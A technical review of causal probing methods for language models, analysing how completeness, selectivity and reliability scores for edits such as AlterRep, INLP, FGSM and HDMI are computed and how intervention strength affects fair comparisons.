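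Both formulas score the activation after the edit without comparing it to the activation before. At BERT's layer 0, the blank carries no information about the subject, so a probe trained there can at best predict the base rate, about (0.7, 0.3) in this data. An edit that does nothing would therefore score 0.6 for removal. Scoring the unedited activations as well would show how much of the completeness comes from the edit.

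Completeness also depends on the probe's confidence, which accuracy does not measure. Tripling the weights and offset of a linear validation probe leaves its answers and accuracy unchanged, but raises a probability of 0.7 to 0.93 and one of 0.9 to 0.999. On the same edited activations, removal completeness then falls from 0.6 to 0.15, and counterfactual completeness rises from 0.9 to 0.999.

An overconfident probe can bias comparisons between removal and counterfactual edits, because it lowers the score of nearly every removal and raises the score of every counterfactual edit that lands on the right side of the probe's decision boundary. Canby and colleagues argue that their framework favours neither type because it tests both with the same probes and sentences. But a fair comparison also needs a probe whose probabilities match how often it is right, and selecting probes by accuracy does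 not guarantee this.

### Selectivity and reliability

Selectivity uses a validation probe for a different property, such as the neighbouring noun's number, and compares its distribution before the edit, P, with its distribution afterwards, P̂:

S = 1 − δ(P̂, P) / m, where m = max(1 − min(P), max(P))

The normalizer m is the largest possible distance from P, reached when all the probability moves to the value that was least likely under P. The second term in the formula never changes m, because 1 − min(P) is always at least as large as max(P). Dividing by m gives the worst possible outcome a score of 0, whatever P is.

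If an edit changes the probe's distribution for the neighbour from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. When there are several non-target properties, Canby and colleagues average their selectivities.

Selectivity measures changes in the probe's confidence, which need not match changes in its answer. A change from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55) turns "singular" into "plural" but scores 0.82, while a change from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.6, 0.4) scores only 0.63 even though the answer stays "singular". The lowest possible score also depends on the direction of the change. If the neighbour starts at (0.8, 0.2), an edit that moves it towards (1, 0) can score no lower than 0.75, whereas one that moves it to (0, 1) scores 0.

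Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, leaves P(target) = 0.9, neighbour moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Removal, leaves (0.7, 0.3), same change to the neighbour | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| No change at all, probe certain of the original value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
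| Target reached, neighbour moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An intervention that does nothing would score 0.5 with an ordinary average, but it scores 0 with the harmonic mean. The F1 score similarly penalizes a classifier that finds every positive case by labeling everything positive. The formula weights completeness and selectivity equally, and this choice affects which intervention strength scores best.

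### What a single reliability score can hide

To calculate reliability, Canby and colleagues average completeness and selectivity separately over the test sentences, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Their wording could also mean that they average the reliabilities of individual edits, but the reliability scores in their final results match the first reading for all six methods.

Averaging completeness and selectivity across edits before taking their harmonic mean can overstate reliability. Suppose that half of the edits have completeness 1 and selectivity 0, and the other half have completeness 0 and selectivity 1. Both averages are 0.5, so reliability computed this way is 0.5, although every edit has a reliability of 0. The error can only favor a method, because the harmonic mean of the averages is never lower than the average of the individual harmonic means. Reporting the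 share of edits that score above, say, 0.8 on both measures would reveal the problem.

The two averages may not cover the same sentences. About 83% of the test sentences have no noun of the relevant kind before the verb, so selectivity for the neighbour's number only makes sense for the other 17%. If completeness is averaged over all 305,000 sentences, as the description suggests, then reliability combines a score for mostly simple sentences with a score for sentences like "The boy with the keys". An edit could work well on the simple sentences and poorly on the others without lowering completeness much.

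Selectivity also covers only the listed properties, and Canby and colleagues list just one. An edit that scrambled the sentence's tense or the meaning of "door" would still get a perfect score as long as the grammatical number of "keys" didn't change. A longer list helps only partly, because selectivity is an average over the listed properties, so an edit that destroys one property and leaves nine intact still scores 0.9.

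The choice of non-target property can also make the selectivity score uninformative. Khorasani and colleagues test their edits on CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tests built from sentence pairs. Their non-target property is the kind of preposition among the last 12 tokens ("of", "in", "with" or "by", another one, or none). In the gender test, all four editing methods have a selectivity of exactly 1.0000 on both language models. The example given for this test, "John walked because ___", contains no preposition. If the other sentences are similar, the right answer is always "none", and the probe can learn to output that regardless of the activation.

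A selectivity that is always 1 inflates reliability. On the gender test with Pythia-70M, AlterRep has a completeness of 0.5000, which combined with a selectivity of 1 gives a reliability of 0.6667. Each sentence pair supplies one edit from male to female and one from female to male, so an edit that always produced "female" would get the same scores.

Instead of using the list, we could measure how much an edit disturbs the rest of the activation space. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues do this for amnesic probing and find that Mean Projection and LEACE distort the remaining space less than INLP. But we can learn little from the size of a disturbance about what it affects. In the earlier toy example, steering moved the activation twice as far as AlterRep at α = 1 but disturbed the neighbour much less.

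### Reading activations that no sentence produced

The validation probes learn only from unedited activations, so an edited activation may be unlike anything in their training data. Canby and colleagues discuss this problem for INLP and AlterRep, which use the same classifiers in their experiments but differ greatly in completeness. A counterfactual edit that makes the subject of "The boy with the keys" plural should produce an activation like the one for "The boys with the keys", but removing number has no natural counterpart, because an English subject is always either singular or plural. The probe's output for an activation without number may therefore be arbitrary.

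Canby and colleagues broadly accept this explanation and conclude that the problem is the idea of removing a property, not INLP or R-LACE in particular. They may be right, but accepting the explanation also weakens the measurement. Completeness could be low because number information survived the removal, or because the probe is unreliable on activations unlike those it was trained on, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

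Khorasani and colleagues keep edited activations out of the validation probe's training data so that the probe detects what the model encodes and does not learn to compensate for the edit. Including counterfactually edited activations would defeat the probe's purpose. At α = 1, for example, AlterRep mirrors activations, and a probe trained on the mirrored activations with their original labels would learn the reversed rule and predict the original labels, as if there had been no edit.

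A newly trained probe would be a more informative test of removal. If it could still predict subject number from the edited activations, the removal left traces. The frozen model might be unable to use those traces, so this test can overstate how much number information still matters. But it would distinguish surviving information from guessing.

Counterfactual edits can also move representations out of the familiar region, as AlterRep did at α = 4 in the toy example. A linear probe's confidence keeps growing along the probe's direction, so an extreme edit can have a completeness near 1 even when the probe has no data near the edited representation.

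FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack were developed as adversarial attacks, which can change a classifier's output without changing what an image shows. Similarly, a gradient edit might make the interventional probe predict "plural" without changing the grammatical number that BERT goes on to use. A separate validation probe detects this if the edit affects only the interventional probe. But adversarial images often work on classifiers other than the one they were designed for, even when those classifiers were trained on different data. Such transfer is more likely here because the validation and interventional probes come from the same grid of network designs and predict the same property from the same layer.

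As a check, Canby and colleagues repeat the measurements with linear validation probes. The results for the gradient edits are very similar, and the ranking of the methods is mostly the same. AlterRep, INLP and R-LACE have lower selectivity, and INLP and R-LACE also have higher completeness. Canby and colleagues expected these differences because linear edits change the kind of information that linear probes detect. They trust the neural probes more because those can also detect information encoded nonlinearly.

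This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one probe design, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because both kinds of probe were trained only on unedited activations and could make the same mistakes on edited ones. Agreement between a linear and a neural probe also does not rule out adversarial examples, which can transfer between these two kinds of classifier.

The results of Khorasani and colleagues are somewhat reassuring about transfer between probes. On the agreement sentences, FGSM edits have a completeness of only 0.58 on Llama-3-8B and 0.44 on Pythia-70M, so changing the interventional probe's output does not automatically change the validation probe's. Their own method uses no interventional probe. It edits the last layer to raise the model's score for the target verb relative to the original verb, and its completeness is 0.94 on Llama-3-8B and 0.93 on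 Pythia-70M. In this case, the number that the validation probe predicts changes along with the model's relative scores for the two verbs. This comparison is harder to make for edits in earlier layers or for properties without a matching pair of words. Tests such as RAVEL avoid validation probes by scoring edits on the model's behaviour.

### Should removal lead to fifty-fifty?

The uniform target for removal is debatable. About 70% of the subjects are singular, so someone who knows nothing about a particular sentence should predict (0.7, 0.3), not (0.5, 0.5). The formula gives this prediction a completeness of 0.6, even though it uses no information about the sentence.

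Canby and colleagues reply that two uses of removal need different targets. When the aim is to protect a sensitive attribute, such as a person's gender, the risk is that someone trains a new classifier on the edited activations. That classifier can learn the base rate, so (0.7, 0.3) is the best a removal can achieve. In causal probing, the model is frozen and the validation probe has never been trained on edited activations. Neither could have learned what to output when number is missing, so Canby and colleagues see no reason to expect either to output the base rate. They argue that the probe should favour neither value if the activation doesn't.

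The distinction is sound, but the conclusion does not quite follow, because a probe can learn the base rate from ordinary training data, without edited activations. Suppose singular and plural activations form two equally wide bell-shaped clouds, one on each side of zero. If 70% of the examples are singular, the best linear probe has an offset of b = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, so halfway between the clouds it assigns singular a probability of σ(0.85) ≈ 70%. The validation probes learn from data with the original mix of singular and plural subjects, because Canby and colleagues preserve that mix when they balance the two properties. BERT may also have learned a preference for singular verbs during its original training.

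Switching to a base-rate target would make the same failure look less serious for singular subjects than for plural ones. A removal that does nothing leaves a singular subject at (1, 0), which is only 0.3 away from (0.7, 0.3), but leaves a plural subject at (0, 1), which is 0.7 away. With the uniform target, both are 0.5 away. Training the validation probes on equal numbers of singular and plural subjects would remove most of the conflict between the two targets, because the base rate would then also be uniform.

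The choice of target also does not explain why the removal methods scored so poorly. INLP and R-LACE have a completeness of about 0.3 in the last layer, so the probe still assigns its predicted value a probability of about 85% on average. A probe that predicted only the base rate would assign 70%. Either information about grammatical number survives these edits, or the probe makes confident predictions on activations from which it cannot decode number.

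The frozen-model argument is limited because later layers can recover a removed property from other words without further training. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's layers at a time and trained probes on the layers above. After a removal in any of the first seven layers, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The layers above recovered much less when the word itself was masked. In that case, probe accuracy stayed between 33% and 42% after a removal in the second layer.

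Canby and colleagues run their main comparison on BERT's last layer because no attention layer follows it that could restore the removed property. For edits in earlier layers, they suggest measuring completeness and selectivity with validation probes in later layers. A removal in layer 3 would then count as complete only if the property was still missing in those later layers.

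## Which methods come out best when each is given its own best setting?

Canby and colleagues ran six methods over a wide range of strengths and compared them at the strength where each was most reliable. On BERT's last layer, AlterRep, a linear method, was the most reliable by a wide margin. In the published version of the study, which adds four more models, they conclude that nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable than linear ones. The two results are compatible because AlterRep's lead depends on the model and the layer.

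### The comparison on BERT

The collection by Linzen and colleagues contains more than a million sentences. Canby and colleagues kept only those where BERT's vocabulary includes both forms of the verb, such as "opens" and "open". To choose the probes' own settings, they set aside 5% of each training portion of the 40/40/20 split described earlier.

The candidate settings were 29 radii between 0.005 and 5 for the three gradient methods, and 41 ranks from 0 to 40 for INLP and R-LACE. For each method, the table shows the setting with the highest reliability when the edit targets the subject's number.

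| Method | Kind of edit | Best setting | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | α = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, counterfactual | ε = 0.112 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear, counterfactual | ε = 0.112 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear, counterfactual | ε = 0.112 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removal | r = 8 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
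| R-LACE | linear, removal | r = 33 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep beats the gradient methods mainly on selectivity. The gradient methods can also reach full completeness with a larger ε, but that disturbs the neighbouring noun's number even more. This fits how the methods work, since AlterRep edits only a few directions and FGSM moves nearly every coordinate.

PGD and AutoAttack are better than FGSM at fooling the probe they attack, but they do slightly worse here, where a separate validation probe measures the edit's effect. At the same ε, PGD's completeness is 16 points lower than FGSM's. This is probably because PGD follows the interventional probe's boundary more closely, including quirks that the validation probe doesn't share. PGD may also move the activation less than FGSM does.

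The standard errors are all below 0.002, so the choice of test sentences doesn't explain the ranking, but these errors probably don't include the variation from retraining the probes.

These standard errors also suggest that completeness and selectivity cover the same sentences after all. PGD's completeness averages 0.73 with a standard error of 0.0016. Scores between 0 and 1 with that average would have a standard error of at most 0.0008 over all 305,000 test sentences. Canby and colleagues must therefore have averaged completeness over no more than about 80,000 sentences, most likely the 50,000 with a neighbouring noun that they used for selectivity.

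### A puzzle about AlterRep's best setting

After AlterRep at α = 0.1, the validation probe gives the target value a probability of 100% on practically every sentence, whether the target is singular or plural. After INLP, it still gives one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. The AlterRep result is surprising if α has the meaning it had in the toy example, because α = 0.1 then adds only a tenth of the removed component, with the opposite sign, to INLP's result. We would expect such a small change to leave the probe with fairly even probabilities for the two values.

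The length of the classifiers' weight vectors could explain this. The edit multiplies by the weight vector w twice, so its size grows with the square of w's length. If w has length 10 instead of 1, α = 0.1 puts the activation ten times as far beyond the boundary as its mirror image. The formula Canby and colleagues give does not scale the weights to length 1.

If this explanation is right, their α = 0.1 could be a stronger edit than the α = 4 that Ravfogel and colleagues used when they introduced the method, and AlterRep's score of 0.83 may be too low. Completeness is already perfect at α = 0.1, so a smaller α might keep it near 1 and disturb the neighbour less.

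### Removal against counterfactual edits

INLP and AlterRep give the clearest comparison between removal and counterfactual edits because both use the same classifiers. INLP erases what the classifiers found and has a completeness of 0.33, while AlterRep reverses it and has a completeness of 1.00. In the first version of the study, from 2024, Canby and colleagues took this as evidence against removal in general, since all four counterfactual methods were more complete and more reliable than both removal methods. They attribute the weakness of removal to its aim of producing an activation without grammatical number, which no real sentence produces.

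The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. Reliability gives selectivity and completeness equal weight, and INLP and R-LACE are the two most selective methods in the table. If selectivity counted twice as much, INLP would score 0.54, R-LACE 0.50 and FGSM 0.49 at the same settings. AlterRep would still score much higher, at 0.79. The gradient methods could raise their scores somewhat by using a smaller ε.

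The best ranks are also odd. INLP's most reliable setting removes 8 directions, but Lasri and colleagues needed 26 at the blank in layer 11, so INLP at r = 8 may not have finished removing the property. R-LACE's best rank here is 33, although a single dimension was enough for gender in BERT. This suggests that R-LACE's reliability changed so little with r that small fluctuations decided which rank was best.

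The comparison includes only two removal methods, INLP and R-LACE, both of them older. It omits LEACE and Mean Projection, which damage the rest of the activation less than INLP does. But INLP and R-LACE do worse than the other methods because of their completeness, not their selectivity, and a better linear eraser would not necessarily be much more complete when the validation probe is a neural network.

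### How the conclusion changed between versions

The 2024 version covers only BERT's last layer. In it, Canby and colleagues wrote that linear methods might be preferable for causal probing, and they offered two explanations for AlterRep's success. One was that a linear probe is too simple to memorize accidental associations in its training data, so an edit based on it damages correlated properties less. The other was that BERT's last layer may encode information more linearly than earlier layers do.

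Later results fit the second explanation better. By February 2025, Canby and colleagues had repeated the comparison in every layer of BERT, still the only model they tested. The gradient methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep overtook them only in the last few layers. Its lead there was smaller when they used linear validation probes, which are more sensitive to the side effects of linear edits. If linear methods were selective because they are simple, AlterRep should have had the same advantage in every layer.

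The published version, from December 2025, adds GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia (160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT also sees the words after the blank. AlterRep, first on BERT, came second to last on GPT-2. In the abstract, Canby and colleagues list three findings:

1. Every method trades completeness against selectivity.
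2. More complete and more reliable methods have a greater effect on the model's behaviour.
3. Nonlinear methods are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

The weakness of removal, a headline result in 2024, is not among them.

BERT's last-layer scores and the grids of ε and r are the same as in February 2025. The new conclusion therefore comes from the additional layers and models, not from a new implementation or finer tuning on BERT. Neither the paper nor Canby and colleagues' project page explains why the emphasis changed. The one correction to the BERT results changes AlterRep's selectivity from 0.78 in the first version to 0.72. Only 0.72 gives a reliability of 0.83.

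### How far does "almost always" reach?

The six methods don't allow a clean comparison of linear with nonlinear edits, because all three nonlinear methods are counterfactual, while two of the three linear methods, INLP and R-LACE, are removal methods. If removal methods score badly for reasons unrelated to linearity, these two make linear methods look worse than they are. Canby and colleagues mention nonlinear removal methods in their review of earlier work but don't test any. To isolate the effect of linearity, we have to leave out INLP and R-LACE and compare AlterRep with the gradient methods. On the two largest Pythia models, we can only compare AlterRep with FGSM, because Canby and colleagues ran only those two methods and INLP there.

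The result also depends on which layers we count. On BERT, the gradient methods win in nine of the twelve layers, and AlterRep wins in layers 10 to 12. All the edits are at the blank, and as we saw earlier, erasing number there made a large difference to BERT's choice of verb only in layers 10 to 12. It made almost no difference in layers 1 to 8, so most of the gradient methods' wins are in layers where an edit at the blank has little effect on the verb.

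The scores mean less in the lowest layers, because the blank contains little information about the subject there. A high completeness score there shows that the edit can push the probe toward "plural", but not that it replaced a grammatical number BERT had stored.

AlterRep in a late layer is still the best of these six methods for studying how BERT chooses between "opens" and "open". For GPT-2, the evidence favors the gradient methods. The published conclusion reasonably summarizes wins and losses across layers and models, but it isn't enough to choose a method for a particular layer of a particular model.

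### Do more reliable edits change the verb more often?

Canby and colleagues also measured how much each edit lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the verb. On BERT, accuracy generally fell further as the edits got stronger. More complete and reliable methods also caused larger losses. This would support the completeness and reliability scores, since an edit that succeeds in making the subject plural should make the model choose the plural verb. But Canby and colleagues note that this argument assumes the model uses subject number. If it doesn't, even a perfect edit should not change its accuracy.

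BERT does appear to use subject number, so that condition is less of a worry here than the kind of edit, which affects both measurements. A perfect removal may lower BERT's accuracy by only about 29 points, while a perfect counterfactual edit can lower it by about 98. On BERT's last layer, the four most reliable methods are all counterfactual, so they would tend to cause larger losses than the removal methods INLP and R-LACE even if reliability had no connection with the effect on the verb within each kind of edit.

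Comparing counterfactual methods only with each other avoids this problem. How low accuracy falls is also informative. An edit that scrambles the activation should make the model choose between the two verb forms at random or always choose the singular, which gives an accuracy of 50% to 70%. An edit that reverses number should push accuracy toward zero. Accuracy far below 50% is therefore good evidence that an edit did something specific to number, while a drop from 98% to 65% could come from scrambling alone.

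### Editing without a probe

The probe-free method of Khorasani and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is called Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention (HDMI). Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In the last layer the score is linear in the activation:

z(word) = w_word · h + b_word

Each word has its own weights w and offset b, which are part of the model. To turn a singular subject into a plural one, HDMI increases the margin between the two verb forms:

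margin = z("open") − z("opens")

The gradient of this margin with respect to h is w_open − w_opens. HDMI takes K steps of size α in that direction, and Khorasani and colleagues use K = 30 and α = 1. When several words can express a property, they add up the scores of the words on each side, for example "are" and "were" against "is" and "was".

In the last layer the gradient doesn't depend on h, so all 30 steps point the same way and the whole procedure reduces to

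h' = h + 30 (w_open − w_opens)

This is a steering vector that differs for each pair of verbs. In earlier layers, the gradient passes through the rest of the network and can change from step to step. Khorasani and colleagues ran their main experiments in the last layer, so those results are for a linear edit.

In the toy example, suppose the score for "opens" equals the activation's first coordinate and the score for "open" equals minus that coordinate. The gradient is then (−2, 0). One step takes "The boy with the keys" from (2, −1) to (0, −1), and a second takes it to (−2, −1), which is the activation for a plural subject. The neighbour's coordinate doesn't change because the toy model's output ignores it. Thirty steps would take the activation to (−58, −1), far beyond that of any real sentence. How far 30 steps go in a real model depends on how much the two words' weights differ.

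Khorasani and colleagues prove that, for an edit of a given length, no other direction in the last layer increases the margin more. Raising only the target word's score can raise the wrong word's score even more. For example, if the weights for "opens" were exactly twice those for "open", every point added to "open" would add two to "opens". In their experiment with agreement sentences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, completeness was 0.74 when they raised only the target's score and 0.94 when they raised the margin. Selectivity differed by no more than 0.003.

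Khorasani and colleagues also describe a version for editing text that adjusts activations in anticipation of words several positions ahead. When a user asked it to change "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset", the model wrote "we were upset". In another example, changing "his" to "her" left "the boy" unchanged earlier in the sentence. They give no overall score for this version because no standard dataset exists for such edits.

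The usual experiment changes the model's representation of grammatical number and then tests whether the verb changes. Unlike the other methods, HDMI changes the verb's score directly, so a large enough edit in the last layer always produces the other verb, even if the model doesn't use number to choose verbs. The changed verb is therefore no evidence that the model uses number. The informative result is that changing the verb's score also changes the validation probe's reading of number.

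Even this result is less surprising than it sounds, because if a model nearly always chooses the right verb, the sign of its margin nearly always matches the subject's number. The margin is therefore a very accurate linear probe for number, and a validation probe trained on the same layer is likely to rely on similar directions.

### HDMI's results and their exceptions

On the agreement sentences, HDMI had the highest reliability in both models that Khorasani and colleagues tested.

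| Method | Llama: completeness | Llama: selectivity | Llama: reliability | Pythia-70M: completeness | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Pythia-70M: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

A second table in the same paper gives PGD a reliability of 0.47 on Pythia, but this is probably a copying error, because all three scores are identical to those for Llama. These results aren't directly comparable with those on BERT, because Khorasani and colleagues treat "no neighbouring noun" as a third value of the non-target property.

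They also tested 12 grammatical phenomena from CausalGym and report that HDMI is consistently more reliable than earlier methods. This claim fits the Pythia-70M results, where HDMI was best on eight phenomena, tied for best on three, and slightly behind FGSM and PGD on one. It fits the Llama results less well, where HDMI was best on three, tied for best on four, and behind another method on five.

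Three of those five losses involve filler-gap sentences, where a word such as "what" belongs to an empty position later in the sentence. On one of them, HDMI scored 0.63 and FGSM 0.96. In at least four of the five losses, HDMI's completeness was 1.00 and it fell behind on selectivity. HDMI may change the representation too much, since it takes the same 30 steps whether the model's initial margin in favor of the original word is large or small. Stopping soon after the margin changes sign might preserve more of the other property, and Khorasani and colleagues suggest adjusting the step size.

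HDMI used the same step size and number of steps throughout, so it didn't win through careful tuning. But its competitors had few settings. AlterRep had two values of α, 0.1 and 0.5, and the gradient methods had three listed radii, 0.5, 1 and 10, whereas Canby and colleagues tried 29. The smallest listed radius is more than four times the best radius on BERT. In Llama, which has 4,096 coordinates per activation, it lets the activation move a distance of up to 32. Activations in Llama may be larger than in BERT, so this doesn't prove that the radii were too large. But FGSM's selectivity of 0.33 on Llama is what we would expect from edits that are too strong, and there was no smaller radius to check this against.

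Poor probes also hurt the other methods' results on Pythia-70M. On some tasks the interventional probe was only about 70% accurate, which made AlterRep, FGSM and PGD unstable, so Khorasani and colleagues gave the probes more training data. AlterRep still had a completeness of exactly 0.50 on four phenomena, including the gender test discussed earlier. Not needing a probe is an advantage of HDMI, but because the probes were poor, the comparison is weaker evidence of how AlterRep or FGSM would perform with good ones. HDMI also receives more information, because it is given the exact pair of words to reverse, while the other methods are given only the property's two values.

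The same tables offer an independent check on whether nonlinear edits are more reliable than linear ones. Across the 12 phenomena and both models, FGSM (nonlinear) beat AlterRep (linear) 14 times, lost seven times and tied three times. On the agreement sentences, AlterRep beat FGSM on Llama but lost to it on Pythia-70M. Coarse settings and weak probes affect all of these results, but the results suggest that nonlinear edits have an advantage that is much less consistent than "almost always". HDMI, a linear edit in the last layer, beat both methods on the agreement sentences in each model.

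## How should intervention strength be chosen so that a comparison is fair?

In the comparisons so far, researchers ran each method at its own strength and ranked it by its best score. They could instead have made all the edits the same length, tuned the methods until they changed the subject's grammatical number equally well, or set the same limit on damage to the neighbouring noun. Researchers would be answering a different question with each rule, and the rankings can differ.

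### Equal size, equal success or equal damage

In the toy example, "The boy with the keys" has the activation (2, −1), with the subject's number in the first coordinate and the neighbour's in the second. A perfect edit that makes the subject plural would give (−2, −1). The table compares three methods under three matching rules.

| What we hold equal | AlterRep | FGSM | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
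| Length of the move: 4 | α = 3: (−1.2, −3.4) | ε = 2.8: (−0.8, −3.8) | c = 1: (−2, −1.3) |
| Subject ends at −2 | α = 4: (−2, −4) | ε = 4: (−2, −5) | c = 1: (−2, −1.3) |
| Neighbour moves by 1 | α = 0.67: (0.7, −2) | ε = 1: (1, −2) | c = 3.3: (−11.3, −2) |

If every method is limited to edits of the same size, the result depends on how we measure size. An FGSM edit of length 4 leaves the subject at −0.8, but if each coordinate can move by up to 4, FGSM takes the subject to −2. The gap is much wider in BERT, which has 768 coordinates instead of two. A limit per coordinate therefore favours FGSM, and a limit on total length favours methods that edit only a few directions.

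Matching edits by size makes sense if we want to know which direction has the most effect at a given size. Khorasani and colleagues compare edits of equal size in their proof for HDMI, but not in their experiments. Because they kept HDMI's settings fixed, raising the margin and raising only the target word's score probably produced edits of different sizes. Some of the margin's advantage in completeness may therefore come from the size of the edits rather than their direction.

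Equal completeness is a better rule for most causal probing, because we learn little from an edit that failed to change the subject's number, however small the edit was. We choose a level of completeness, such as 0.9, find the weakest setting of each method that reaches it, and compare selectivity. This rule excludes some methods, such as INLP and R-LACE, which do not reach high completeness at any rank that Canby and colleagues tried. We could lower the level to 0.3 to include them, but we would then be comparing edits that mostly fail.

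We can also set a limit on damage and compare completeness within it. This suits an experimenter who must not disturb the neighbouring noun, but it doesn't stop a method from overshooting. In the last row of the table, steering stays within the limit while pushing the subject almost six times as far from zero as in any real sentence. A sensible version of the rule uses the weakest setting that achieves the highest completeness within the limit.

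The published scores on BERT's last layer already settle some of these comparisons. FGSM's highest reliability over 29 radii was 0.552. None of its settings can therefore have a harmonic mean above 0.552, which gives

S ≤ 0.552·C / (2C − 0.552)

whenever C is above 0.276. At full completeness, FGSM's selectivity is at most 0.38, while AlterRep's is 0.72. If we instead require a selectivity of 0.72, FGSM's completeness is at most 0.45, while AlterRep's is 1.00. AlterRep's lead over FGSM in this layer therefore doesn't depend on having compared each method at its best score.

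The same calculation doesn't settle whether FGSM or INLP is better. At FGSM's completeness of 0.89, INLP's selectivity could be at most 0.31, which is below FGSM's 0.40. But at INLP's selectivity of 0.78, FGSM's completeness could be anything up to 0.43, a range that includes INLP's 0.33, so either method could win under a strict limit on damage.

### A best score depends on its weights

Comparing each method at its own best score lets every method show what it can do, but someone has to decide how much completeness and selectivity count. Reliability counts them equally. If completeness has weight w and selectivity 1 − w, the weighted harmonic mean is

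R = 1 / (w/C + (1 − w)/S)

The table applies several weights to the results from the February 2025 version of the study by Canby and colleagues.

| Weight of completeness | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (C = 1.000, S = 0.716) | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| FGSM (C = 0.892, S = 0.399) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| INLP (C = 0.331, S = 0.779) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

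FGSM ranks above INLP when completeness and selectivity have equal weight, but INLP ranks higher once the weight of completeness falls below about 0.39, where selectivity counts a little over one and a half times as much. AlterRep stays ahead of INLP until the weight of completeness drops to about 0.05. AlterRep's first place is therefore robust, but the order of FGSM and INLP depends on a choice of weights that many readers won't notice.

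The crossing point of 0.39 is only approximate, because the settings in the table are the best ones for equal weights. With a different weight, we would have to tune both methods again. Suppose a smaller radius gave FGSM a completeness of 0.60 and a selectivity of 0.51. At equal weights, this setting would score 0.551, slightly below the published one. With selectivity counting double, it would score 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the published setting, and would match INLP. INLP might also improve at another rank.

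The weights on completeness and selectivity should depend on what the experimenter wants to conclude. If the verb doesn't change and the experimenter wants to conclude that BERT doesn't use subject number, the main danger is an incomplete edit, so completeness should count more. If the verb does change and the experimenter wants to attribute the change to subject number, the main danger is that the edit also damaged something else, so selectivity should count more. The experimenter has to fix the weights before seeing whether the verb changes, because otherwise it's easy to pick whichever weights support the result.

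### The whole trade-off curve

We can avoid choosing weights by reporting results for every setting. For each level of completeness c, we find the highest selectivity that a method achieves with completeness of at least c. The method's trade-off curve plots these values against c.

Method A dominates method B if A's curve is never below B's and is above it somewhere. For every setting of B, some setting of A is at least as complete and at least as selective. A's best setting therefore scores at least as high as B's on any score that rewards both measures, whatever the weights. A also does at least as well as B when the two are compared at equal completeness or under an equal limit on damage. A may still do worse when they are compared at equal size, because neither completeness nor selectivity takes size into account.

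If the curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the useful result is the completeness at which they cross. If A is more selective up to a completeness of 0.6 and B is more selective above that, an experimenter who needs nearly complete edits should use B. Averaging over the curves, for example by comparing the areas under them, brings back the weighting problem, because the area counts every level of completeness equally, including levels at which the edit hardly works.

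LEACE contributes only one point, but we can give it a curve by applying a fraction t of its edit:

h' = h + t·(h_LEACE − h)

Setting t = 0 changes nothing, and t = 1 applies the full edit. The guarantee against linear classifiers holds only at t = 1, but intermediate values let us measure how much damage LEACE does for a given amount of erasure.

### How text changes as steering gets stronger

Research on steering language models includes larger comparisons that vary the intervention strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods, prompting and fine-tuning on two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The steered model has to answer an ordinary instruction while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then gives the answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing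 fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

For most methods, Wu and colleagues scale the steering vector to length 1, then multiply it by a steering factor and by the concept's largest activation in a set of example texts. The same factor therefore moves the model's activation further for concepts whose largest activation is higher. They test 500 concepts at two layers in each model.

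AxBench chooses the steering factor separately for each method and concept. The model answers ten instructions at each of 14 factors. AxBench uses five of the instructions to pick the best factor and the other five to compute the reported score. Prompting and fine-tuning have no steering factor, so they are evaluated only on the second five.

Raising the steering factor lowered the instruction score for every method. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, so the strongest settings were worse on both measures. In the later layers, the concept score mostly kept rising. For someone who has tested only one strength, a stronger edit could therefore help or hurt, depending on the layer and the strength they started from.

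Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it. It had the highest concept score of the steering methods at any given instruction score, so its curve dominates theirs, at least on these two measures. This is better evidence for ReFT-r1 than its average score alone.

| Method | Average overall score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
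| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Steering with the difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Steering along a linear probe's weights | 0.098 |

The last row matters for causal probing because a direction that detects a concept well can still be a poor direction for changing it. On a standard measure of detection where 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 0.940 and the difference of averages scored 0.942. When the two were used as steering vectors, their scores differed by more than a factor of two, even though each had its own best strength for every concept.

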